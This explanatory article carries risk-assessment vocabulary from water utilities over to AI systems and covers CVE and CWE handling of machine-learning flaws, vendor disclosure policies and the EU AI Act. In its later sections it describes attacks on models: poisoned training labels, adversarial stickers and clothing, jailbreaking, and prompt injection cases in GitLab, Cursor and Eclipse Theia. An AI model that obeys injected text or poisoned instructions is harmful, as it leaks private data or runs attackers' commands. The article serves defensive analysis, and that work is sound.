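# Vulnerability analysis of AI systems: training data, learning algorithms, sensors and the decision cycle

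## Risk, threat, vulnerability and critical element

Vulnerability analysis finds the weak points of a system before an accident or an attack exposes them. The analyst lists the parts the system depends on, works out what could harm each of them and how easily, estimates the damage, and recommends protections. Engineers use it on power grids, ports, dams, water supplies and computer networks. In the United States, it reached the water industry soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research centre, adapted a security method from the nuclear weapons industry for water utilities, according to *Protecting Our Water From Terrorism*, an article in the trade magazine The Driller. Federal law now requires every community water system that serves more than 3,300 people to assess its risks from malevolent acts and natural hazards, and to review the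 assessment every five years.

Like infrastructure, an AI system depends on parts that can fail, and analysts can study them in much the same way. These parts include the training data, the procedure for updating the model, the sensors that supply its input, and the people and machines that act on its output. The terms risk, threat, vulnerability and critical element come from infrastructure protection, and a small water plant provides a simple example of each.

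### The vocabulary, on a plant with one pump

A hypothetical town of 12,000 people draws its water from a river. A plant treats the water, and a single electric pump lifts it into a tower, from which it runs down to the houses. The pump's motor stands in a basement near the riverbank. An operator controls the pump from a computer connected to the internet.

A threat is a person, group or event that could cause harm, such as a burglar, a hacker or a flood. When the threat is human, the word implies both the means and the intent. The US Department of Homeland Security's official lexicon of risk terms (DHS, 2010) distinguishes a threat from an "adversary", who may have the intent without the capability. For example, someone who wants to shut down a plant but doesn't know how is an adversary but not a threat.

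A vulnerability is a condition of the system that lets a threat cause a harmful or forbidden result. The basement is one, although in a dry year it harms nobody. The missing second pump is another, and so is a factory-set password on the control computer. (Which flaws of an AI system deserve the word is a matter of dispute.)

Exposure is the degree to which a threat can reach a vulnerable element. If a second town has the same pump in the same kind of basement, but on a hill, its plant is as vulnerable to flooding as the first but less exposed to it. Similarly, disconnecting the control computer from the internet reduces its exposure to remote intruders but does not fix its weak password.

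The consequence is the loss that follows. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidance on Risk and Resilience Assessments for Small Community Drinking Water Systems* (2024), written for plants of about this size, covers economic loss to the utility and to the area it serves, as well as severe illness or death. For the town, these would be the repair bill, closed shops and schools, and any harm to hospital patients once the water tower runs dry.

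A critical element is a component whose failure or corruption makes the whole system fail at its task. In a water utility, the pump is critical, but the billing computer is only an asset, because water keeps flowing when it crashes. J100, the American water industry's standard, similarly defines a critical asset as one whose "absence or unavailability" would significantly degrade the utility's ability to carry out its mission (reproduced in a Water Research Foundation webinar, 2020). That wording fits a pump better than it fits the water, since a contaminated river delivers as much water as a clean one, and utilities have to treat contamination as a separate danger. The definition used here includes corruption to cover such cases, which are common in AI systems because a model with corrupted training data usually keeps running and producing answers.

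Risk connects the other terms. DHS defines it as the potential for an unwanted outcome, as determined by the outcome's likelihood and consequences.

### The formula

Analysts usually write the relation as a product:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Here threat (T) is the probability that somebody attempts the attack or the natural hazard occurs within a set period, such as a year. Vulnerability (V) is the conditional probability that the system suffers serious harm, given such an attempt or hazard. Consequence (C) is the size of the loss, in money, lives or days without water. For a period of one year, T × V is the probability of a harmful event, and multiplying by C gives the average annual loss. Willis, Morral and colleagues (2005), in *Estimating Terrorism Risk*, urged the Department of Homeland Security to define terrorism risk consistently as expected annual consequences.

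The word "vulnerability" therefore has two senses, which are easy to confuse. It can mean a condition, such as the basement, or the number V, which expresses how much that condition matters in a flood.

In an invented example, a flood reaches the pump house one year in fifty (T = 0.02), half of such floods would ruin the motor (V = 0.5), and a ruined motor costs the town $4 million in all. The risk is 0.02 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $40,000 a year. If the utility raises the motor above the usual flood line and V falls to 0.05, the risk falls to $4,000 a year, so the work is worth doing if it costs up to $36,000 a year.

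A second pump can also lower V, but it hardly does so if it is in the same basement as the first, because one flood can disable both. DHS gives an example of two barriers against an attack that fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3; the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03. This multiplication is valid only when the failures are independent, and the failures of two pumps in one basement are not.

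The formula has no separate term for exposure. In the example, exposure is included in T, which counts only the floods that reach the pump house. An analyst could instead count every flood on the river in T and include the chance that a flood reaches the pump house in V. Either approach is defensible as long as the analyst counts exposure only once.

For some threats, T carries little information. EPA sets the annual likelihood of a cyberattack on an American water system at 100 percent. With T at 1, the formula reduces to V × C, and a utility can lower its risk only by becoming harder to break into or by losing less when an attack succeeds. The figure describes the sector, not any particular plant. An earlier edition of EPA's threat figures, *Baseline Information on Malevolent Acts for Community Water Systems* (2019), presented such values as a starting point that each utility should raise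 or lower to fit its own situation.

The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports on terrorism risk, found that the literature centres on the three factors of threat, vulnerability and consequence. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called it "philosophically suitable" to treat risk as a function of the three. That function need not be a product, and critics object to simply multiplying the factors, especially where an intelligent attacker chooses the target.

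### The steps of an assessment

Guides differ in detail. Most assessments contain these six steps:

1. List the assets. EPA's categories for a water system run from the river and the pipes to sensors, control computers, laboratory work, billing, chemicals and key staff. They also include fences and locks, which analysts would normally class as protections, because the law has utilities assess them too.
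2. Rank the assets by importance. For each one the analyst asks what the system could no longer do without it. Small utilities in New York State that complete the *2022 WSEP Small System Vulnerability Assessment Template* (2022) end up with a list of their single points of failure. The pump would be at the top.
3. Find the weaknesses of the important assets, such as the basement and the password.
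4. Match weaknesses to threats. The result is a set of pairs, for instance "pump, flood" and "control computer, intruder". EPA advises small utilities to select malevolent acts that are prevalent in the country, that can exploit a weakness at the plant, and that could do significant economic or public health damage.
5. Estimate the consequences of each pair.
6. Choose protections. Against an attacker these should deter, delay, detect or respond; against a natural hazard they help the utility prepare and recover.

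The order is not fixed. *Required Water System Update*, a CSRwire press release, describes the first of J100's seven steps as "What assets do I have? Which are critical?" J100 then covers threats and consequences before likelihood.

Much of a risk assessment depends on judgements made before any calculation. On its page for the *Vulnerability Self-Assessment Tool*, a free program for utilities, EPA recommends limiting the quantitative part to the few assets and threats with the highest risk. This is sensible because a plant has hundreds of possible asset-threat pairs, but an asset left off the first list never gets a risk estimate, however dangerous its failure would be.

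The last step is more complicated when the threat is a person, because people, unlike floods, react to protections. DHS calls this threat shifting. For example, a barrier around one government building may lead attackers to pick the unprotected one next door. A countermeasure can therefore move a risk instead of removing it, although the move may still delay attackers or leave them only a less damaging target.

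### A complicated machine and a system of systems

All six steps require the analyst to know where the system ends and who can change it. This is easy to establish at the pump house, but in larger systems it is often the hard part of the analysis.

Maier (1998), in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, observed that the term "system of systems", taken literally, does not distinguish such systems from any others. Even a personal computer would qualify, because its disk drive and screen are each systems. He proposed two criteria. The first is operational independence, which means that each component system can still do useful work by itself if the whole is taken apart. The second is managerial independence, which means that the component systems are acquired separately, actually run separately, and keep an existence of their own while taking part in the whole. Size, complexity and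 geographic spread are not criteria.

In Maier's military example, a missile is a complicated machine because its motor and guidance sensor have no purpose apart from the missile. An air defence network of radars, missile batteries and command centres, with no single authority that buys or commands all of it, is a system of systems. The network would no longer be one if a single body bought and ran everything and removed any redundancy that let the parts work alone.

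The difference determines who can repair a weakness. The missile's chief engineer can order a new sensor. Nobody in the air defence network has that power over all its members, so they have to agree on common standards for exchanging information. Maier traced many failures to developers who believed that they had more control than they did. Axelsson and Kobetski, in *Towards a Risk Analysis Method for Systems-of-Systems Based on Systems Thinking*, drew the lessons for risk analysis. The parts' independence limits the available protections, though it sometimes provides redundancy. Because the parts have separate managers, those managers have to do the analysis jointly. The analysis also has to be continuous, because each part changes on its own schedule. A review every five years may suit a pump, but it would be too infrequent for software that its supplier updates every month.

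### How a machine-learning system is built and used

In machine learning, developers choose a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A procedure then sets these parameters from examples, whereas a programmer writes the rules of an ordinary program.

Data comes first. To build a model that recognises pedestrians, developers collect street pictures, and people label each one with what it shows. During training, an algorithm runs the function on a picture, compares the output with the label, calculates how wrong the output is, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this until the improvement stops or the budget runs out. In symbols, training looks for parameters θ that make the average error

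(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

small, where xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label, f_θ(xᵢ) the function's output, L the measure of error and n the number of examples. Only the n collected examples appear in that expression. How the model performs on any other picture depends on how much the picture resembles them, and developers check this, in part, with labelled examples that they kept out of training.

The trained model is a file of numbers. When the system runs, a sensor delivers an input, such as a camera frame, and the model computes an output from it, perhaps "pedestrian, 94 percent". Another program or a person then turns the output into an action, such as braking.

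An attacker can interfere before or after a model is trained. Poisoning corrupts the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model so that it gives a wrong output. The attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker can influence the system, therefore extends from whoever gathers and labels the training data to whoever acts on the model's output.

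### A rental fleet of automated cars

An imaginary company rents out automated cars in one city. The cars are identical and run the same software, which has three blocks.

| Block | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Readings from cameras, radar and lidar (distance measurement by laser) | A list of nearby objects, with their type, position and speed |
| Location | Satellite positioning signals, wheel and motion sensors, a street map | The car's position and heading |
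| Decision and control | The object list, the position, the customer's destination | Commands to the steering, motor and brakes |

The perception block contains a trained model. The company records journeys, pays contractors to label the recordings, retrains the model from time to time and sends the new version to every car. Staff in a control room can stop a car remotely. Other organisations run the positioning satellites, the map service, the mobile network and the city's traffic lights.

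A single car is a complicated machine by Maier's criteria, because its three blocks are useless on their own. The fleet meets only one of the two criteria, because each car can drive without the others but one company manages them all. The fleet, satellites, map service, network and traffic lights together form a system of systems. The company cannot improve the satellite signal, so it has to build cars that can cope with a bad one.

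An inventory of the depot would list the cars, chargers and spare cameras as assets but miss the labelled recordings, the contractors, the training software, the model file, the update server and the map. Any of these can cause a moving car to register a wrong object or a wrong position.

J100's question about absence understates how critical the model file is. If the file were missing, the cars would stay parked and customers would complain, but if it were present and wrong, the cars would still drive. To rank elements, the analyst has to consider both cases and how many cars share the element, because a broken camera affects one car while the model file is in all of them.

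Weaknesses are harder to find in an AI system than at the pump house, where an inspector can see that the motor is below the flood line. An engineer can learn very little from reading a model's parameters, so the company has to look at how it gathered the data and test how the model performs. For example, it can check whether the recordings include snow, how often the perception block misses a cyclist at dusk, and whether the location block compares the satellite position with the wheel sensors or accepts it unchecked.

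Axelsson and Kobetski offer a useful sentence pattern for matching weaknesses to threats: a loss occurs if the system is in a hazardous state when some condition applies outside it. In their example, a pedestrian is injured if a car's brakes do not work when the pedestrian walks into the road in front of it. For the fleet, an example could be that a pedestrian is injured if the perception block leaves her off the object list when she crosses in falling snow. All the hardware in the fleet example is working. The threat is the weather, but if the condition were a doctored road sign instead of snow, the threat would be a person. Exposure also varies across the fleet's assets. Anyone on the pavement can put something in front of a camera, but few people can reach the recordings, unless the company accepts recordings from its customers.

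Axelsson and Kobetski's categories of loss apply to the consequences step: death or injury, material damage, an unfulfilled mission, leaked information, and purely economic harm. The analyst estimates each loss twice, once for an error in one car and once for the same error in every car on the same evening.

Protections can act on any factor of the formula. Restricting who may add recordings makes poisoning harder to attempt. A radar that confirms the objects detected by the camera lowers the chance that one bad input causes a collision. Driving more slowly in snow reduces injury if a collision does happen, and releasing a new model to ten cars first, instead of a hundred, limits the harm it can do to a tenth. Because the company does not own the map, it has to negotiate with the supplier or build its own check into the cars.

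## When a flaw in an AI system counts as a vulnerability

The rental fleet's perception model will make mistakes. It may overlook a cyclist at dusk or misread a road sign that somebody has covered with stickers. Every model makes errors, so an analyst needs a rule for deciding which ones count as vulnerabilities.

A common definition comes from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that receives reports of software flaws and helps the affected companies respond. CERT/CC counts a set of conditions or behaviours as a vulnerability if it makes it possible to violate an "explicit or implicit security policy". A security policy sets out what may and may not happen in a system. At the water plant, for example, one policy is that only the operator may stop the pump. A vulnerability can be caused by a programming error, a design decision, a configuration, an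 unexpected interaction between systems or a change in the environment.

The word "implicit" matters a great deal for AI. The car company may never have written down that its cars must stop at stop signs, but everyone on the road relies on them to stop.

Policies are harder to state for a model that is right only most of the time. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, suggested using an acceptable rate of false alarms or misses as the policy. An attacker can push the error rate over that limit by supplying inputs that would otherwise be rare. They admitted that security analysts find such statistical policies difficult to reason about. An average can also hide a dangerous failure. If the cars miss one stickered sign every time, that junction is dangerous even though the citywide error rate hardly changes. The limit therefore has to hold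 for inputs that an attacker can choose, as well as on average.

### A catalogue number for an algorithm

Security teams track software flaws through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue run by the American non-profit MITRE. Each entry has a number, and by August 2020 there were about 140,000 entries. The US National Vulnerability Database lists only flaws that have a CVE number, and when federal rules order agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, people usually take "known" to mean "in that database". Many companies also use scanners that compare their installed software with the catalogue.

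Spring and colleagues asked what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE numbers. They began with gradient descent, the usual method for adjusting a model's parameters during training. CERT/CC had published a warning that attackers can cause arbitrary misclassifications in models trained this way, but the warning had no CVE number.

Under the rules of the time, the flaw in training models with gradient descent seemed to deserve a vulnerability number. The organisations that assign these numbers had wide discretion over what counts as a vulnerability. The rules also determined how many numbers to assign. If programmers can implement a specification safely, each product that fails to do so gets its own number. If no safe implementation exists, a single number covers the specification and every product that uses it. For example, the arithmetic that computers use for fractions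 has known errors, but programmers know how to handle them safely, so each product that fails to do so would get its own number. Nobody knew a safe way to train a model with gradient descent, so one number would have covered every product containing such a model.

The difficulty was finding someone responsible for a fix. A standards body publishes the specification of MD5, a cryptographic algorithm that has a CVE number, but gradient descent has no such owner. The researchers who published it are the nearest thing to a vendor, but it would make little sense to hold them responsible for maintaining it decades later.

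Several of the paper's authors and CERT/CC's analysts preferred to put the flaw in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's separate list of general types of mistake. Besides the missing owner, they noted that some models never receive input from an attacker, and that many organisations must promptly fix anything with a CVE number, which nobody could do for this flaw. Spring and colleagues made no final recommendation.

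Trained models are easier to treat as products, because a model is a file with a version and a publisher. In one example, a printed pattern on a T-shirt hid its wearer from two popular person detectors. A CVE entry for those detectors' model files could include specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, for which a deceptive pattern is harder to make. But developers copy and adapt published models, and tracking all the descendants would be laborious. As of 2020, an attacker could defeat any model whose defences they knew, so every released model would have had an open entry. Spring and colleagues expected at most several hundred new CVE numbers a year, compared with the 20,000 or so that the programme assigned in 2019. They also feared that researchers would publish fewer models if they saw a CVE number as damaging to their reputation.

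Even an identifiable publisher may not be the right recipient of a report. Many companies build products on a model they bought from someone else and cannot change. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) recommended that such companies either pass reports to the model's provider or disclose which models they use, so that researchers can report to the provider directly.

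### When the patch is a new model

A patch usually fixes ordinary software by removing the faulty code. No line of code causes the perception model to misread a stickered stop sign. The error comes from the training data and the training procedure together, so the nearest equivalent of a patch is retraining. The company would add correctly labeled pictures of stickered signs, run the training again and replace the model file in every car.

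*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) summarises a workshop where security, AI and legal specialists discussed what makes this difficult. Retraining can be expensive or infeasible, and a model that resists attacks better may do worse on normal inputs. If a company updates its model continuously, a flaw may exist only briefly. If many devices carry their own adapted versions, a fix for one may not work on the others. The fleet has a single model file, which makes distribution simpler, but the company would still have to repeat its other tests, because the new model might recognise the stickered sign but miss cyclists that the old one detected.

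Apple may have made a repair of this kind in 2019. According to the CVE entry for a flaw in Face ID, the company's face-recognition lock, Apple fixed the flaw by "improving Face ID machine learning models". Apple published no details, so outsiders cannot tell what it changed or how well the change worked.

If no fix is available, the owner can reduce the harm, which security teams call mitigation. The car company could check each detected sign against a map, filter suspicious images before they reach the model, or have the cars slow down at junctions regardless of what the camera detects. Musser and colleagues expected AI developers to rely on such measures more than other software companies do, and to leave more systems online with known flaws.

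### The comparison with broken ciphers

Vulnerability managers have dealt with flawed algorithms before. In the early 1990s, researchers found weaknesses in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), then a widely used cipher, and these affected every product that relied on it. MD5 computes a short fingerprint of a file, and by 2008 attackers could in practice produce two different files with the same fingerprint. Spring and colleagues thought MD5 was probably the last case in which the profession had to handle a flaw in an algorithm itself.

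Like DES and MD5, gradient descent has a flaw in its mathematics that careful programming does not remove. Engineers could replace DES and MD5 with stronger algorithms, although doing so was slow and costly, but they had no secure training method to replace gradient descent. The cryptographic precedent is therefore a good argument that an algorithm can have a vulnerability, but it gives no reason to expect that anyone will fix the one in gradient descent.

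### Why the environment matters

Allen Householder of CERT/CC, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, has used aeroplanes to illustrate the role of the environment. Buildings had no vulnerability to aeroplane impacts until aeroplanes were invented, though the buildings themselves had not changed. Spring and colleagues similarly argued that machine-learning systems had no vulnerability involving stickers on stop signs until there were self-driving cars.

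This means a model file has no fixed list of vulnerabilities. If a photo-album program and an automated car use the same image model, misreading a stop sign puts a photo in the wrong folder in the album but can kill someone in the car. The same applies to language models. MITRE's description of one common weakness, reproduced in CVE Find's *Détail du CWE-1427*, lists offensive text as one possible consequence. If the model's output goes to a program that executes code, an attacker may be able to run commands on the computer.

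An analyst's assessment can become outdated even if the model does not change. If the photo-album company later sells its model to a carmaker, somebody has to repeat the analysis for the car.

### Three cases

A memory error in a machine-learning library is the easiest flaw to classify as a vulnerability. TensorFlow, Google's free library for building models, contained a buffer overflow, a bug that lets a program write data beyond the memory reserved for it. Attackers can often use such bugs to crash a program or take it over, which violates any sensible security policy. The code has an owner, and a patch can remove the bug. The flaw received the number CVE-2018-10055, as flaws in other kinds of software do.

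Misreading a stickered stop sign also meets the CERT/CC definition if the model is in a car, because it violates the implicit policy that cars stop at stop signs. The company that put the model in the car is responsible, since neither the inventors of gradient descent nor the city that owns the sign can change how the car responds. Retraining may help against one sticker design, but an attacker can try another, so the company also needs protections outside the model.

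It is less clear what counts as an attack on such a model. Musser and colleagues mention people who wear sunglasses to make face recognition harder, which most people would call normal behaviour. The car company can partly avoid this question because it has to deal with both snow and stickers on signs, which may expose the same weakness.

The chatbot is the hardest of the three to classify. Users sometimes persuade a chatbot to break its developer's rules, which is known as jailbreaking. If the result is a rude poem that only the user sees, the chatbot has broken a content rule, but the user has gained no access to anyone's data or computer. Whether this is a vulnerability depends on whether the developer's security policy covers content. A developer who promises that the chatbot will never give instructions for making a weapon has a stronger reason to cover content in that policy.

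The answer changes once the chatbot can read private files or act on a user's behalf. An attacker can then reach other people's data through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in the text that the model processes. GitLab, a platform for software projects, had such a flaw. According to the entry for CVE-2024-3303 in GCVE's *CWE-1427 Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, a discussion that outsiders cannot read. The entry lists the affected versions, as it would for any other bug. Here the policy is explicit, the owner is known and customers can install a new version, even though the language model may remain as easy to mislead as before.

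### Do AI flaws fit existing vulnerability management?

People who think flaws in AI systems count as vulnerabilities look at the result of an attack. If private data leaks, the company has to stop the leak, whether the attacker exploited a language model or a database. Piao and colleagues found signs of this view in company policies, many of which simply add AI products to the list of things researchers may test. Musser and colleagues also thought standard risk management could cover AI flaws with some adjustment.

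Marcus Comiter took a very different position in the Belfer Center's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a model is reliable only on inputs like its training examples, and that an attacker can invent an unlimited number of others, such as a stop sign with a few pieces of tape. In his view, attacks exploit this limitation rather than mistakes that a programmer could correct, so clean data and flawless code would not remove the attacker's advantage. He concluded that no current method could produce an AI system immune to attack.

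He also pointed out that AI reverses the usual conditions for disclosure. Researchers argue about when to publish flaws in ordinary software because most people don't know about them and they are fairly easy to fix. With AI, the flaw is already widely known but nobody knows how to fix it, so a system built around finding flaws and distributing patches does not help much.

Defenders of existing practice can reply that security teams already manage flaws they cannot fix, for instance by restricting a risky file-sharing service to a trusted local network when removing it is impractical. An entry without a patch still gives the owner instructions to limit access or stop using the product. Comiter himself accepted that ordinary security measures make some attacks harder, because attackers often have to steal or alter data first. He also accepted that researchers might eventually find a technical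 solution to some of the problems.

Comiter argues that if a flaw will last as long as the product, it has to be considered before anyone buys or builds the product. He proposed a suitability test based on an AI system's value, how easy it is to attack, the likely damage, what would be lost without it and the available alternatives. A social network's filter for extremist content might pass, because a successful attack would leave the network no worse off than having no filter. A military system that identifies enemy aircraft by radar might fail, because the enemy can study its own aircraft and prepare an attack without stealing anything.

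The two positions are largely compatible. Comiter is persuasive about models, but his conclusion does not apply to whole systems, where engineers can add a second sensor, restrict what a chatbot may read or require a person's approval. An analyst can therefore list the car's vulnerability to the stickered sign and look for protections around the model, while assuming that the model's weakness will remain. The suitability test is most useful where such protections are unavailable or inadequate.

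### What AI companies accept as a vulnerability

Companies have to decide whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability whenever an outside researcher reports one. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, which they took from product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They collected 168 policy documents, coded the passages about AI, and used archived versions to follow changes up to August 2025.

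Of the 264 companies, 36 percent had no public channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18 percent mentioned AI flaws. The researchers classed 46 companies as proactive because they accept at least some reports about AI or provide a separate channel for them. Another 115 did not mention AI, and 103 either had no channel or refused such reports. Companies with no policy on AI flaws may still fix them, as Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did when it patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code.

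The policies treated different kinds of flaw very differently:

| Type of flaw | Times in scope | Times out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Unauthorised actions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying a model through its answers (extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Confident false statements (hallucination) | 1 | 6 |

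The counts are small, but the pattern roughly fits the CERT/CC definition. Companies accept reports that describe a violated security goal and often reject those that describe only undesirable text. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that full prevention may be infeasible. OpenAI excluded problems with model behaviour from its reward scheme because they are "not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". This reasoning is close to Comiter's, though OpenAI used it to redirect the reports to a separate channel, where it still accepted them.

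Discrimination, toxicity and misinformation accounted for 41 percent of the AI incidents that Piao and colleagues compared with vendors' public policies, but only 5 percent of vendors accepted reports about such content. The incident database relies heavily on news reports, which probably cover visible failures more than quiet security breaches. The study also could not observe private reward schemes or internal testing, so a weak public policy does not prove weak security.

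### One report for several recipients

Researchers who find a flaw in several models also have to deal with each company's own form and criteria for accepting reports. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. Many AI researchers did not know which reporting channels existed.

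FLARE-AI is a free tool for reporting flaws in AI systems. The reporter first answers a few questions that classify the problem, and the form then shows only the relevant fields, six of which are compulsory. It produces a standard report that the reporter can download or send to several developers, security centres and incident databases at once. It also includes guidance on child sexual abuse material, because a careless reporter could break the law by sending such material as evidence.

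The tool uses the word "flaw" more broadly than CERT/CC uses "vulnerability". A flaw can violate a policy on safety or other undesirable effects, not just security. A researcher can therefore report a jailbreak without first proving that it is a vulnerability. The recipient still has to decide what to do with the report, and easier reporting may increase the number of reports waiting for a decision.

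Participants in a July 2026 conference described sharply rising workloads, according to the CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026). A Cisco engineer quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) counted 48,171 new CVE entries in 2025 and forecast about 70,000 for 2026. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project that also lists bias and performance problems, had only 40 public vulnerability entries when Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*. AI flaws are more common than that, so the low count mostly reflects how few people record them there.

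### Where the CVE and CWE programmes stand

In practice, CVE numbers go to AI flaws that somebody can tie to a product, such as the GitLab flaw. Another example, from June 2026, is CVE-2026-46580 in Eclipse Theia, a platform for building programming tools. GCVE records that versions before 1.71.0 automatically loaded prompt files from a project folder, so a malicious project could change the AI agent's instructions. The CVE Program also advises against assigning a number if the only affected set-up is unsupported or has no meaningful real-world security relevance. This resembles Householder's point about aeroplanes, since the same code may deserve a number in one setting but not in another.

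General types of AI weakness go into the CWE list, as the CERT/CC analysts wanted for gradient descent. Since before the 2020 paper, the list has included an entry for image and sound recognition that fails on manipulated inputs. MITRE's *CWE-1427* covers prompt injection, and analysts may use it to classify real vulnerabilities. But in version 4.20 of the list, MITRE noted that it was "still difficult" to separate common attacks on AI from the weaknesses that make them possible. It asks analysts to check whether a weakness is specific to AI or is an ordinary software weakness in an AI product.

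### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

European law uses the term broadly. Article 15 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their use, output or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in the water supply, so the rule could apply to a European utility that used AI to protect its pump from dangerous operating conditions. Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, which are covered by separate vehicle legislation.

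The article lists several "AI specific vulnerabilities", including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make a model fail. It requires, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that exploit them. These provisions apply whether or not a patch exists. The protections have to suit the circumstances and the risks, which allows for mitigation when a developer cannot repair the model.

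Feedback loops come under a separate requirement on robustness, which applies even without an attacker. A feedback loop occurs when a system's output influences the data it later receives. For example, cars that wrongly avoid a street collect no new recordings there, so the error may persist. If a high-risk system continues to learn after its release, its developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs affect future inputs, and must deal with any loops that remain.

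These duties do not apply yet. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) gives the original start dates as 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI built into regulated products. The Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). European standards bodies are still writing the technical standards that most companies would use to show compliance. Until those are ready, developers have to judge for themselves how much resistance to poisoning or manipulated inputs is enough.

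## Training data: bias, blind spots and poisoning

Suppose the car company recorded journeys only between May and September. Its perception model would have no pictures of snow to learn from, although nobody meant to leave snow out. This is data bias, a systematic difference between the training data and the conditions in which the company uses the model.

A blind spot is a kind of input on which a model fails far more often than its average error rate suggests. For these cars, snow may be one and cyclists towing trailers another. Someone who discovers a blind spot can exploit it without altering the training data, by putting that kind of object in front of a camera.

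In poisoning, the attacker creates the weakness. A dishonest labelling contractor could mark stop signs with a particular sticker as something else, and the next version of the model would learn the mistake. (Attackers can also poison a model that keeps learning in use, but the cases here all concern data that reach the model before its release.)

Bias, blind spots and poisoning need different responses. Recording journeys in winter corrects the bias, but it doesn't fix a blind spot that the company hasn't noticed. If the dishonest contractor also labels the winter recordings, the new data may be poisoned too.

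### How bias gets into the data

Training data can differ from the conditions of use in several ways, none of which requires bad intent:

- The recordings leave out a condition altogether, as with snow.
- They include it, but much less often than the cars will meet it. A company that records mostly on main roads will have few pictures of children playing in side streets.
- The labels contain a repeated mistake. Contractors might label people in wheelchairs as "other object" because the instructions never mentioned them.
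- The equipment differs. Pictures from an old camera may not look like those from the model now in the cars.
- The world changes after the recording, for example when the city allows electric scooters.

*AI and Critical Systems* (Laplante, Milojicic and colleagues, 2020), a forecast about AI in power, transport, health care and similar fields, warns that unbalanced data may lead to unfair decisions in health care or finance. A model trained on many examples of one class and few of another leans towards the larger class.

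Because training lowers the average error over all the examples, a common kind of input counts for more than a rare one. Suppose the company has 100,000 labelled pictures, 2,000 of which show cyclists with trailers. Lowering the error rate on the other 98,000 by one percentage point corrects 980 pictures. To correct as many trailer pictures, training would have to lower their error rate by 49 percentage points. A large model can often fit both groups in the training set. But 2,000 pictures cover fewer of the angles, loads and lighting conditions that the cars will meet, so the model is still more likely to fail on a new picture of a trailer than on a new picture of a car.

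A blind spot can therefore arise without any data bias in the strict sense. If trailers make up 2 percent of the recordings and 2 percent of what the cars encounter, the recordings represent trailers in the right proportion. The company may still need to collect extra pictures of trailers to make the model safer, even though this would make the data less representative.

Unfairness can also come from data that match the conditions of use. If a bank trains a model on the past decisions of loan officers who turned down applicants from one district, the model will probably continue the practice. The records may be complete and accurate, but they show whom the officers rejected, while the bank wants to know who would have repaid.

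### What the average error hides

Take a model that errs on 0.2 percent of common inputs and on 40 percent of a rare kind that makes up 2 percent of use. Its average error is the sum of the two error rates, each multiplied by its share of use:

0.98 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.00196 + 0.008 = 0.00996

In a test of 1,000 ordinary inputs, the developers would expect about ten errors and could report that the model is right 99 percent of the time. About eight of those errors would come from the 20 inputs of a rare kind.

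An attacker who always picks the rare kind of input succeeds 40 percent of the time, about 40 times the average rate. In ordinary use, the owner is protected because only 2 percent of inputs are of this kind, but the attacker raises that share to 100 percent. A policy that allows an error rate of at most 2 percent would therefore fail badly under attack, even though it holds in ordinary use. Spring and colleagues pointed out this problem with error-rate policies.

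Lowering a model's average error rate does not necessarily protect it from attack. If the developers removed every error on common inputs, the average would fall to 0.8 percent, but the attacker would still succeed 40 percent of the time. A second model that errs on 1.5 percent of every kind of input has a higher average error rate than the original, but an attacker gains nothing by choosing which kind of input to use against it.

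The 40 percent figure applies to an attacker who knows which kind of input the model handles poorly but not which examples it will get wrong. With three attempts, such an attacker would have a 78 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.6³) if the failures are independent. An attacker with a copy of the model can test inputs in private and use only those the model gets wrong, which may bring the success rate close to 100 percent. But a second sensor or a human check can catch some of the errors before they cause harm.

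### The argument that data bias is a vulnerability

Laplante and colleagues mention in passing that training can cause "a bias (a vulnerability)", on the ground that training is only as good as its data. They do not argue the point further. A full argument needs four premises:

1. The data leave some inputs poorly learned.
2. An attacker can find those inputs.
3. The attacker can supply them to the system.
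4. Harm follows when the model gets them wrong.

No training set covers every situation, so a model will handle some inputs poorly. Whether an attacker can find those inputs depends on access to the model. Someone with a copy can search for them by computer, and someone without one may still guess, for example, that self-driving cars trained only on summer driving will struggle in snow.

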